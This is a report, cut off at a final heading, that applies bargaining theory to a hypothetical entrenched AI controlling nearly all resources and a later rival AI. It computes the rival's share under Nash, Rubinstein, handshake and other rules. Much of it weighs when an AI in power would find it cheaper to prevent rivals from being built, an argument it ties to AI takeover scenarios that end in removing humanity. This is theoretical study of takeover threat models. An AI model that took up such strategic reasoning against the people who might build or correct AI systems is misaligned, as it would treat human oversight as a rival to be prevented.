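# What share a late-arriving rival AI could bargain from an entrenched one, and when prevention is cheaper

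## The question and the bargaining theory it needs

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how two parties divide something when both would gain from an agreement and either can refuse it. Economists apply it to wages and prices, and political scientists apply it to war and peace. It also applies to a scenario that some writers on artificial intelligence have in mind. One AI has come to control nearly all resources, and people, or some other party, then manage to build a second AI that has different goals. The newcomer is weak but not helpless, and it may grow. The two AIs can fight or agree on a division. How much would the newcomer get?

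The question matters because *The Problem* (2025), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) both argue that an AI in control of the world would remove humanity to keep people from building a rival AI. The argument's strength depends on how large a share the rival could bargain for once it existed, and on how many resources it would take to prevent people from building it.

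In this report, the entrenched AI is the one already in control, and the rival is the newcomer. Three quantities describe their situation. The rival's chance of winning if the two fight now is p. The fraction of all resources that the fight would destroy is d. The rise in strength, Δ, is how much p will increase if the entrenched AI lets the rival grow. Nobody knows the true value of any of them. The worked example below sets p at 0.02 and d at 0.05, so the rival is unlikely to win and the fight is fairly destructive, but readers can easily substitute other values.

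### What there is to divide

The two AIs divide resources that total 1. A deal gives the rival a share x and leaves the entrenched AI with 1 − x, where x can be any number from 0 to 1.

The disagreement point, or threat point, is what each party gets if they make no deal. Here they fight, and the winner takes whatever survives. The rival wins with probability p and then owns the surviving share, 1 − d, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to it, which is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. Fighting is worth 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 to the entrenched AI. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses the same set-up for two states in a dispute over territory.

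This arithmetic treats a 2% chance of everything as exactly as good as 2% for certain. It assumes that the AIs are risk-neutral, meaning that each values resources in direct proportion to the amount. This assumption suits an AI that wants as much of something as possible better than one with a modest goal that a small share would satisfy.

The two fighting values add up to 0.95 because a fight destroys the other 0.05. A deal saves that 0.05, which is the surplus, and in this set-up the surplus always equals d, whatever the value of p. The rival will refuse less than 0.019, since it can expect that much from fighting, and the entrenched AI will refuse to give up more than 1 − 0.931 = 0.069. Any share for the rival between 0.019 and 0.069 leaves both better off than a fight would.

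That is a wide range for the rival, whose best deal is more than three times its worst. For the entrenched AI, the same range runs from 0.931 to 0.981, a difference of about 5%. Where they settle therefore matters a great deal to the rival, and it has to be determined by something other than the arithmetic so far.

### Nash's solution

The best-known way of picking it comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, a paper of eight pages. Nash imagined two highly rational bargainers, equal in bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of what the other wants, and asked how much each should expect to get. The paper measures what they want in numerical utility, a scale on which a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. (Nash's illustration is a Mr. Smith, who will get either a Buick or a Cadillac tomorrow on the toss of a coin.)

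Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, rather than modeling the haggling, and showed that only one settlement meets them all. Textbooks count four conditions, or axioms. Nash numbered three and built the other into the way he measured utility.

- Efficiency: the bargainers do not settle on a deal if some other deal would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
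- Scale invariance: the units in which each one's utility happens to be measured make no difference, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if they would choose a certain deal from a large set, and some of the deals they would not have chosen drop out, they still choose it.

The only settlement that satisfies all four is the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, where a gain is what a party gets from the deal minus what it would get at the disagreement point. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that this settlement gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No possible deal can now have gains that sum to more than 2, because mixing a small enough share of such a deal with the (1, 1) deal would give a product above 1. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the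 line where gains sum to 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry allow only (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

Maximizing the product of the gains does not always make them equal. In Nash's own example, Bill trades Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities the paper assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. They have only a few goods to trade and can't divide them. Nash says that if they also had money, and both valued it in proportion to the amount, they would make the trade with the largest total gain and then one would pay the other until their profits were equal.

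Resources play the part of money between the two AIs. For a rival's share x, the product to maximise is

(x − 0.019) × (1 − x − 0.931)

which is the same as (x − 0.019) × (0.069 − x). It is zero at both ends of the range and largest exactly halfway, at x = 0.044. The rival gets its fighting value of 0.019 plus half of the surplus, 0.025. The entrenched AI gets 0.931 plus the other half, which makes 0.956. In general the Nash solution gives the rival p(1 − d) + d/2.

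So a rival with a 2% chance of winning gets 4.4% of everything, and more than half of that comes from the damage that a fight would do. The formula behaves in a way that is easy to miss until one tries other numbers:

| p | d | Rival's value from fighting | Rival's share in the Nash solution | Most the entrenched AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.069 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
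| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.190 | 0.215 | 0.240 |

Cutting the rival's chance of winning to a twentieth, from 0.02 to 0.001, reduces its share by well under half. Raising the destruction from 0.05 to 0.20 more than doubles its share, even though its prospects in a fight become slightly worse. For a weak rival, then, the destruction d matters more than the chance of winning p. In practice the two probably move together, since a newcomer with almost no hope of winning may not be able to do much damage either. In that case, the fourth row of the table overstates its share.

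Symmetry is one of two features of Nash's theory that deserve some suspicion when the parties are this unequal. In the formula, the entrenched AI's strength affects only what it would get in a fight, and the two AIs then split the surplus as equals. Someone who thinks that an AI with 98% of the power would also have an advantage in bargaining will reject the symmetry axiom and the figure of 0.044 that depends on it.

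The other is the disagreement point. In Nash's simple case, neither party can affect the other without its consent, so if they fail to agree, they go their separate ways. In a fight, each can harm the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where the parties can make threats. The example here takes the fight as given and leaves out the threats.

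### Why a fight needs an explanation

Political scientists have long asked why states would ever fight if every fight destroys something that a deal could have saved. The standard treatment, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), sets aside wars that come from irrational leaders and wars that leaders start because others will bear the losses. Setting aside the second kind matters little here, because an AI that acts as a single agent has no soldiers or taxpayers to bear its losses. The remaining case is two rational parties that each bear their own losses and know beforehand that war will be destructive. They could have agreed at the start on whatever division the war ends in, and kept what the fighting consumed.

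In Fearon's illustration, two parties bargain over $100. Either can instead start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if a party wins with probability p, and the expected losses from fighting are c₁ for that party and c₂ for its opponent, both prefer any share for that party between p − c₁ and p + c₂. The same formula gives the range for the two AIs. The rival's expected loss is pd, or 0.001, and the entrenched AI's is (1 − p)d, or 0.049, so the range is again 0.019 to 0.069. Nearly all of the expected loss falls on the entrenched AI, because it will almost certainly own whatever the fight destroys.

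The same idea is familiar to people who write about superintelligence. *Values handshakes*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. When they meet, they may be tempted to fight, but each risks being wiped out, both would divert resources from paperclips or thumbtacks to weapons, and even the winner may come out weakened. In the proposed alternative, a values handshake, the AIs divide resources or merge their goals in proportion to their strength.

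Fearon's result assumes that there is some true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. It also assumes that neither side has a taste for gambling and that the thing in dispute is divisible. Fearon thinks the last assumption fails less often than people suppose, because parties can add side-payments or draw lots. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Matter and energy seem easier to divide than a throne. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility does not explain war by itself, because even when the thing in dispute cannot be divided, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting. The problem is that neither side can be held to them, since whoever loses a draw of lots can still start the war.

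Given those assumptions, several familiar explanations of why two sides fight are incomplete: no higher authority forbids it, one side expects to gain from it on balance, or one side is getting stronger. The last explanation bears most directly on a rival AI. A rising power does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has every reason to offer its enemy concessions, now and later, that would make an attack not worth the trouble. Fearon asks what stops it from doing so.

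He finds two main answers. One is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each can get a better deal by exaggerating. Suppose the rival has good grounds to put its chance of winning at 0.10, while the entrenched AI puts it at 0.02. The rival will then accept no less than 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, the entrenched AI will offer no more than 0.069, and they will fight. The rival could announce its true strength, but a rival with a chance of 0.02 would gain by making the same announcement, so the entrenched AI has little reason to believe it.

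The other answer is a commitment problem. A deal exists that both prefer to fighting, but one of them will later want to break it, and nobody can enforce it. Suppose the rival takes its 0.044 today and grows until its chance of winning has risen by a Δ of 0.20, to 0.22. Fighting is now worth 0.22 × 0.95 = 0.209 to it, and it will demand at least that much. The entrenched AI can then expect to keep at most 0.791, whereas it could have expected 0.931 from fighting at the beginning. If it expects this, and the rival has no way to bind its future self, the entrenched AI does better to fight at once, although both would have preferred the original deal if it could have lasted.

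Powell gives reasons to take commitment problems more seriously than private information as a cause of war. In the simple model with nothing hidden, a party always prefers satisfying its opponent to fighting, however large the concession. Even against a rival with a 90% chance of winning, the entrenched AI could concede 0.855 and keep 0.145, whereas a fight would leave it an expected 0.095. Yet some real wars broke out as uncertainty cleared. As Britain grew surer during 1939 of what Hitler wanted, it became less willing to satisfy him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information, because after a few years of combat each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do. According to Powell, large and rapid shifts in power drive the main kinds of commitment problem, including preventive war. A newly built AI that improves quickly would be such a shift, and if both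 AIs know p and Δ, neither has private information about strength, so the remaining problem is commitment.

### Four views

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what an entrenched AI would do. One view is that a weak rival gets only about what its chance of winning is worth, roughly 0.02 in the example, because the parties settle in proportion to strength. Another is that the rival can get more, because the entrenched AI also loses by fighting and would give up part of the surplus to avoid it. A third is that the entrenched AI loses less through prevention than through any deal it would have to make later. Prevention here means stopping anyone from building a rival, or destroying the rival before it grows. A fourth view is that a deal limiting the rival's growth is better than prevention, because it addresses the danger from Δ without the losses from destroying anything.

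## The view that a weak rival gets only what its chance of winning is worth

On the simplest view, the rival's share matches its chance of winning a fight, so a rival with a 2% chance gets about 2% of everything. This rule underlies the values handshake, but writers on superintelligence usually present it more as a rule of thumb than as an argued conclusion. Bargaining models provide a better argument for roughly the same share, though the result depends on whether the entrenched AI can tolerate long negotiations.

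### The values handshake

The best-known account is Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a blog essay posted on April Fools' Day and meant partly as a joke. The idea may be some years older, since the LessWrong wiki entry *Values handshakes* also lists his story about a newly awakened superintelligence, *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017). Alexander wrote the story about five years before reposting it.

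Alexander suggests, almost in passing, that two AIs that trusted each other could merge into one that shared the values of both "in proportion to their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)". If an AI that wants paperclips has a 60% chance of winning and one that wants thumbtacks has a 40% chance, and they agree on these odds, both rewrite themselves as a new AI that turns the universe into a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. For the entrenched AI and its rival, the mix would be 98-2.

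The appeal of the rule comes from prediction. If both AIs can forecast a war accurately, Alexander argues, fighting it becomes redundant, and they can skip to the result. For risk-neutral AIs, dividing by the odds gives each one what it would expect from a war that destroyed nothing. (Perfect forecasters would know the actual winner, so p would be either 0 or 1, and a weak rival would usually learn that it gets nothing. Averaged over the possible forecasts, its share would still be 0.02.)

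Alexander prefers a merger to a treaty that splits the universe in half. Some resources may be better for making paperclips and others for thumbtacks, and merged AIs would present a united front to any third party. Merging might also make the deal harder to break. But the merged AI's goal has to be to produce the agreed mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Suppose it were told instead to maximize 0.98 times the number of paperclips plus 0.02 times the number of thumbtacks. If each takes the same amount of matter, the merged AI would make only paperclips, because a paperclip counts for 49 times as much as a thumbtack, and the rival would get nothing instead of the 2% it agreed to.

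In the terms of bargaining theory, the handshake divides the surplus in the same ratio as the odds. The rival gets its value from fighting, p(1 − d), plus a fraction p of the surplus d:

p(1 − d) + pd = p

In the example, the rival gets 0.019 + 0.001 = 0.020 and the entrenched AI gets 0.931 + 0.049 = 0.980. The destruction d cancels out, so a rival with a 2% chance of winning gets 2% whether a fight would destroy 1% of all resources or half of them.

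The same result follows from a variant of Nash's theory that drops the symmetry axiom. In this asymmetric solution, which *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) attributes to Kalai, bargaining power determines how much weight each party's gain receives. The weights enter as exponents, so if each AI's bargaining power equals its chance of winning, the product to maximize is

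(x − 0.019)^0.02 × (0.069 − x)^0.98

and it is largest at x = 0.020.

The mathematics doesn't determine the weights, so using the odds needs an argument. A weak rival's poor odds already reduce what it can expect from fighting, and weighting the surplus by the same odds counts its weakness twice. Perhaps strength in a fight does carry over into bargaining, but Alexander gives no reason why it should. The rule also fits poorly with one of his reasons for making a deal at all, which is that a losing superintelligence might do terrible damage, perhaps even destroy the universe. Under the rule, a rival that could do this would get no more from the handshake than a harmless one with the same chance of winning.

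Later in the essay, Alexander suggests that AIs might even give weaker parties more than their strength warrants. On this reasoning, an AI does better across all the situations it might have been in if it is the kind that is generous when strong and can expect the same treatment when weak. Alexander is discussing a pact among superintelligences in different universes. An entrenched AI that already knows it is the strong one would follow this reasoning only if it cared how it would have fared as the weak one.

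### A single offer

A firmer argument starts from how the two AIs would bargain. The simplest version is the game that Powell uses in *War as a Commitment Problem*, in which one party proposes a division and the other can accept it or fight. If the entrenched AI makes the proposal, it offers exactly 0.019, the rival's fighting value, because the rival would fight over anything less and the entrenched AI has no reason to offer more. The rival is indifferent between accepting this offer and fighting, but it accepts, because if there were any real chance of a refusal, the entrenched AI would offer slightly more to remove it.

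The entrenched AI gets the whole surplus and keeps 0.981, which is 0.05 more than it could expect from fighting. The rival gets p(1 − d), a little less than its chance of winning. Greater destruction now lowers the rival's share slightly, instead of raising it as in Nash's symmetric solution.

The rival's share here depends on who makes the offer. If the rival made the only proposal, it would ask for 0.069, and the entrenched AI would accept. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) leaves games with only one proposal out of its survey because they give one side all the bargaining power by assumption.

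They are also skeptical of final offers in general. A party can say that an offer is its last, but the other can ignore this unless the first party would want to follow through if refused. Suppose the rival answers the offer of 0.019 by asking for 0.03. The entrenched AI would rather keep 0.97 than fight for an expected 0.931, so it will not attack over the difference. Something else has to explain why it could hold the rival to 0.019.

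### Taking turns

In 1982, Rubinstein analyzed a game in which two parties take turns proposing a division, for as long as they like. A party that refuses an offer makes a counteroffer in the next round. Impatience pushes them to agree, because a share that arrives one round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1.

Suppose two equally patient parties are dividing a total of 1, and whoever makes the offer expects to get m. The other party can refuse and become the proposer in the next round, which is worth δm to it today. The proposer therefore has to offer δm and keeps the rest, so m = 1 − δm, which gives m = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526 and the other party 0.474. With δ at 0.99, the shares are 0.5025 and 0.4975. If the rounds are very short, going first gives almost no advantage and the parties split almost equally. Rubinstein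 proved that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on threats it would not want to carry out, and that the parties agree in the first round.

The more patient party gets a larger share in this game. When rounds are short, a party that discounts the future three times as fast as its opponent gets a quarter of the total. If each party instead loses a fixed amount every round, the party that loses less per round gets everything if it makes the first offer, and everything except an amount equal to its own loss for one round if it doesn't.

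An equal split is far from 0.02, but so far neither side has been able to fight, and neither has had any income during the talks. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that as the rounds of such games get shorter, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, provided that one picks the right disagreement point. The right point depends on why the parties want to settle.

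When parties settle to avoid losses from delay, the disagreement point is what each receives while the dispute lasts. In wage talks during a strike, for example, it is the income of the workers and of the firm during the strike. What a party could get by walking away matters only if it is better than what the party would get by bargaining, in which case the party gets exactly the value of walking away. A worker who could bargain for $30 an hour gains nothing from a job offer elsewhere at $25, but an offer at $35 forces the employer to pay $35.

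Either AI can walk away from the talks only by fighting. Suppose the entrenched AI keeps using all the resources while the talks last. It then loses nothing by delaying, and any agreement would take something from it, so talks alone would get the rival a share of zero. The rival's only leverage is that it might fight. Fighting is worth 0.019 to the rival, so it gets a share of 0.019.

This explains why the entrenched AI can hold the rival to that figure. If the rival asks for 0.03, the entrenched AI can refuse without threatening anything, keep using everything, and make the same offer in the next round. Meanwhile the rival gets nothing, and by waiting it can get at best about what it could have had at once.

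Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, derived this result by adding the option of force to Rubinstein's game. If neither side has private information and the rounds are short, at most one party would rather fight than take what it would get from bargaining without the option of force. If there is such a party, it gets exactly what fighting is worth to it, and the other keeps the rest. (Powell subtracts a fixed cost of fighting from each party's chance of winning, instead of destroying a fraction of the prize, but the reasoning carries over.) Even when each side's cost of fighting is private, the party that might prefer to fight gains nothing by making a counteroffer. Making one instead of attacking would reveal that it was less eager to fight, and its opponent would then never offer more than a party that eager would need to accept. The opponent's opening offer is therefore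 effectively final, even though neither side has committed to anything.

A lawsuit over money has the same structure. The defendant usually has the money until a court takes it away, so the plaintiff's leverage is the value of going to trial. As Powell notes, the defendant in effect makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

The entrenched AI's advantage comes from being able to use the resources during the dispute, and having owned them beforehand is not enough. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, nothing in bargaining theory ties the disagreement point to what a party had before the two met.

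### What delay would cost the entrenched AI

The result is very different if the disputed resources stand idle until there is a deal, perhaps because each AI can keep the other from using them. Two equally patient AIs would then split everything in half if neither could fight. But the entrenched AI can expect 0.931 from fighting, so it won't accept less, and the deal gives it exactly that. The rival gets the remaining 0.069, which is its fighting value plus the whole surplus, and more than three times its chance of winning.

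The likely case lies between these extremes. An AI that controls nearly everything would probably keep using most of it during the talks, but it might have to guard some of it against the rival or put off projects that the rival could sabotage. Let u be the fraction of all resources that the entrenched AI can use during the talks, and suppose the rival has no income in the meantime. If the two AIs were equally patient and neither could fight, the rival would get half of the idle fraction, or (1 − u)/2. Since both can fight, the rival's share can't fall below 0.019, because the rival would fight rather than accept less, or rise above 0.069, because the entrenched AI would fight rather than give more.

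| Fraction the entrenched AI can use during talks | Rival's share from talks alone | Rival's share when both can fight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 0.96 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.069 |

So the rival's share stays close to its chance of winning if the standoff idles no more than about 4% of the entrenched AI's resources. If it idles 10%, the rival gets a share of 0.05. The limit is looser if the rival is less patient. A rival that discounts the future three times as fast as the entrenched AI gets only a quarter of what stands idle, so the idle part could reach 8% before the rival's share rose above 0.02. These figures also assume that p is fixed. If the rival grows stronger during the talks, delay hurts the entrenched AI even when no resources are idle.

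Even if the two AIs care little about time, they might still settle because they worry that each refused offer could suddenly end the talks, through an accident or a third party's act. In that case, as Binmore and colleagues explain, the disagreement point is whatever follows the breakdown, and the parties divide the surplus equally. If a breakdown means a fight, the result is again Nash's 0.044. Someone who expects the rival to get only what its odds are worth therefore has to assume that the entrenched AI can let the talks run on with little loss from delay and little risk of an unplanned war.

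The idea that a low offer would be fairly safe has some support. Powell finds that when each side is unsure of the other's cost of fighting, war is least likely if the division expected from fighting is close to the existing one. A rival that has nothing and would win 2% of the time nearly meets that condition.

Still, small changes to the rules of these games can have large effects. Two AIs in a standoff could choose how much to obstruct each other, so what each gets during the talks would depend on their decisions. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows that games of this type can have several equilibria, so the theory no longer picks out a single share. In the standard version, a party can walk away only after hearing an offer from its opponent. Binmore and colleagues report that Shaked let parties walk away as soon as the opponent refused their own offer,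 and also found several equilibria. A threat that the offer is final is believable in some of these equilibria but not in others. Shaked had in mind fast deals over the telephone, but his version may also describe the two AIs better than the standard one if either could attack as soon as the other refused its offer.

### When the rival is almost powerless

Bargaining theory may not apply at all if the rival is weak enough. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the theory to AIs about as powerful as humanity and sets aside those that are dramatically stronger. Goldstein writes that such models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict shrink as the disparity in power approaches its limit.

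The ants have no chance of winning and, separately, they do the person no harm. Someone who comes across a hornets' nest is just as certain to win, but may well walk around it because the hornets can hurt them. In the model, the ants' chance of winning, p, and the harm they do, d, are both zero. How much these matter depends on the kind of bargaining.

If p falls to zero while d stays at 0.05, the rival's share also falls to zero in the single-offer game and under the handshake, so Goldstein's conclusion holds under those two rules whatever the damage. In Nash's symmetric solution, the share falls only to 0.025, half of d. If resources stand idle during the talks, it falls only to 0.05. The share is certain to reach zero under all of these rules only if d falls to zero along with p.

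Even then, a tiny rival may get more than its chance of winning is worth. In the main example, the damage the rival can do (d) is two and a half times its chance of winning (p). If both shrink in that ratio, a rival with a 0.01% chance of winning can cause the loss of 0.025% of all resources. Nash's solution gives it about 0.0225%, which is practically nothing to the entrenched AI but more than twice the rival's chance of winning. For the rival's share to come down to its chance of winning under every rule, the damage has to shrink faster than that chance. This may be unlikely, because to win, the rival has to overcome everything the entrenched AI has, whereas to do damage it only has to reach something valuable.

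## The view that a weak rival can get more than its chance of winning

If the two AIs divide the surplus equally, the rival gets 0.044, more than twice its chance of winning. Each AI gets 0.025 more than it could expect from a fight. This more than doubles the rival's 0.019 but adds less than 3% to the entrenched AI's 0.931.

Equal division also looks generous because the rival gains 25 times its own expected loss from a fight, mostly for sparing the entrenched AI a much larger expected loss. Anyone who expects a weak rival to do this well has to explain why the entrenched AI would agree to it.

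### Why the gains might be equal

Once we subtract what each AI would get from a fight, their positions in Nash's theory are identical. Each can gain between 0 and 0.05, and the more one gains, the less the other does. The entrenched AI controls nearly everything, but that is already counted in the 0.931 it would get from a fight, and none of Nash's axioms implies a larger share of the gains for it as well.

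The subtraction relies on scale invariance, which allowed Nash to set both disagreement payoffs to zero. Anyone who thinks an AI is entitled to more of the surplus because it has 0.931 rather than 0.019 therefore rejects scale invariance as well as equal division.

Another argument doesn't start from axioms. Suppose the entrenched AI offers 0.020, the rival demands 0.044, and they will fight if neither gives way. By giving way, the rival gets only 0.001 more than it could expect from fighting, so holding out is worthwhile if there is more than a 4% chance that the entrenched AI will yield. The entrenched AI keeps 0.956 if it yields, 0.980 if the rival does, and an expected 0.931 if they fight, so it should hold out only if there is more than a 51% chance that the rival will yield. The rival is therefore willing to accept a much higher risk of a fight. In 1930 the economist Frederik Zeuthen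 proposed that the party less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession, and John Harsanyi later showed that concessions of this kind lead to Nash's solution.

This works only if a refusal could start a fight. If the entrenched AI can refuse and keep using everything, as in some models of alternating offers, it loses nothing by holding out, and the rival's share falls back to 0.019.

### What could justify unequal weights

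In the asymmetric version of Nash's solution, a rival with bargaining weight w gets 0.019 + 0.05w. A weight of 0.5 gives it 0.044, and a weight of 0.02 gives it 0.020, the same as the handshake. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) credits Kalai with showing that any weighted problem reduces to an unweighted one with more parties. For example, weights of 0.98 and 0.02 give the same result as 49 bargainers with the entrenched AI's preferences bargaining with one rival.

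This suggests one good reason to give a side more weight is that it speaks for many parties, each with its own stake in the outcome. An AI should not get more weight merely for running on more machines, because either AI could then increase its weight by copying itself.

*Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) objects that weights are meaningless without a rule for setting them, because any efficient division can be produced by some choice of weights. As w goes from 0 to 1, the rival's share covers the whole range from 0.019 to 0.069. The paper bases its own rule on how people perceive differences, which may not apply to AIs.

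The problem also comes up in patent disputes, where a court may have to work out what royalty two firms would have agreed on. According to *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020), a party's weight measures its influence on the negotiation and can reflect tactics or other forces unrelated to how it would fare without a deal. The sequel, *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* (2024), also covers parties that judge each other's bargaining strength by how each would fare without a deal. A party's weight is then a half plus half the difference between its disagreement payoff and its opponent's. The rival's weight is 0.044, so its share of all resources is 0.019 + 0.05 × 0.044 = 0.021.

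So weighting by strength gives nearly the same answer as the handshake, but it assumes that both parties accept strength as the measure of influence. The rival would lose half its share by accepting that measure.

A difference in bargaining skill could also justify giving the entrenched AI more weight, since Nash took symmetry to express equal skill. An AI with far more computing power might be better at guessing the lowest offer its opponent would accept. In Nash's setting, however, each party already knows exactly what the other wants, so skill should matter little. Patience can also bring an advantage, but mostly in models whose disagreement point is each party's income during the talks. A weight for the entrenched AI is possible, but anyone who proposes one should say where it comes from and check that the disagreement point doesn't already include it.

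### How much each AI wants more resources

All the shares so far assume that both AIs are risk-neutral, with utility linear in resources. Many goals instead have diminishing returns, so each additional unit of resources matters less than the one before. An AI with such a goal is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, works through a simple case. The European Union and a country that wants to join are negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Union's utility is 1 − t, where t is the tariff. The candidate's utility is the square root of t, so a certain quarter is worth as much to it as an even chance of getting everything. Nash's solution maximizes

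(1 − t) × √t

and the maximum is at t = 1/3. If both valued the tariff linearly, it would be 1/2.

If 0.01 moves from the candidate to the Union, starting from an equal split, the Union's utility rises by 2% and the candidate's falls by only about 1%, so the product of the two rises. Further transfers keep raising the product until the candidate's share falls to a third, where another small transfer would change both utilities by the same percentage. Kıbrıs notes that, as a general feature of Nash's solution, a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse.

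The two AIs differ from this case because their alternative to a deal is a fight, which is a gamble. If the rival's utility is the square root of its share, a 2% chance of getting 0.95 is worth the same to it as a certain 0.0004. An entrenched AI that could make a single final offer would need to offer only that much, a fiftieth of what a rival with linear utility would require. In Nash's solution, the rival's share falls proportionally less, from 0.044 to 0.025, because the entrenched AI still wants to avoid the fight as much as before.

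The rival gets more if the entrenched AI is the cautious one. An entrenched AI with square-root utility would concede up to 0.088 to avoid a fight, and Nash's solution gives a linear rival 0.053. The effect is much larger if the entrenched AI can be fully satisfied with less than everything. For example, if half of all resources would meet all its wants, it would lose nothing by giving away the other half, whereas a fight would carry a 2% chance of losing everything. It would concede up to 0.51, and Nash's solution gives the rival 0.50. However, an AI with such limited wants may have had little reason to take nearly everything. If it did so for security, it does have a use for the other half.

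The value of a share also depends on what the AI receiving it wants. To a rival that wants as much as possible, 0.044 of all resources is 4.4% as good as having everything. A rival that needs only 0.01 gets exactly 0.01 in Nash's solution, and this satisfies it completely.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns to resources, describes a more extreme contrast. If a risk-neutral AI had an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. With the same chance, the proposal's example of a risk-averse AI would settle for about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would pay. That AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars.

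By the same formula, a rival with a 2% chance of winning would settle for about $4. If its returns to resources diminished 10,000 times more slowly, it would want about $40,000, still a negligible share of all resources. A risk-neutral rival with the same doubts about payment would need a promise of 3.7% of all resources. A risk-averse rival could cost more if it ran as many copies that each wanted their own money, but a million copies at $4 each would cost only about $4 million.

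Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly argues that people should find and satisfy AI wants that take few resources to meet, and compares this to satisfying hunger. Both proposals are meant to help people avoid conflict with the AIs they build. Here they could work against people who build a rival to challenge an entrenched AI, because the entrenched AI could persuade a rival with modest wants to back down by offering to satisfy them, if the rival trusted the offer.

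A rival with modest wants also has a reason to hide them. Kıbrıs explains that under Nash's solution, each party does best to claim to be as little risk-averse as its known preferences allow. A rival with square-root utility would get 0.044 instead of 0.025 if it convinced the entrenched AI that its utility was linear. The entrenched AI has the same incentive, and if both claimed linear utility and believed each other, the rival would get 0.044 whatever their true utilities were.

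### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The most a party could gain is what it would get from a deal that left its opponent only as well off as with no deal.

When both AIs value resources linearly, each could gain at most 0.05. Each therefore gets half of that, and the rival's share is again 0.044. In the tariff example, the solution gives the candidate about 0.38 instead of 1/3, which leaves the Union and the candidate each with a utility of 0.62 out of a possible 1.

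Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which can have odd effects. Put each AI's utility on a scale from 0, for a fight, to 1, for the best deal it could get, and suppose that the best compromise gives each 0.75. Then a new deal becomes available that gives the entrenched AI 1 and the rival 0.7. At any level of utility for the entrenched AI, the rival can now get at least as much as before. Yet Nash's solution selects the new deal, and the rival's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.7. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both rise to 0.77, because the AIs can draw lots between the new deal and the one that is best for the rival.

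The next table gives the rival's share under both solutions, for p = 0.02 and d = 0.05. An AI's utility is linear unless otherwise noted in the first column.

| Wants | Least the rival would accept | Most the entrenched AI would concede | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Rival has square-root utility | 0.0004 | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
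| Rival needs only 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.069 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Entrenched AI has square-root utility | 0.019 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Entrenched AI needs only 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The two solutions never differ by more than 0.003 here. What the AIs want matters far more, as does the choice between dividing the surplus equally and by strength.

Other bargaining rules can differ more. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) studies the relative utilitarian solution, which puts each party's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and maximizes the sum. In the tariff example, it gives the candidate only 1/4. When both AIs have linear utility, every division of the surplus gives the same sum, so the rule allows any of them. But if the entrenched AI's utility has even slightly more weight in the sum, that AI gets the whole surplus.

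### When the AIs disagree about what is fair

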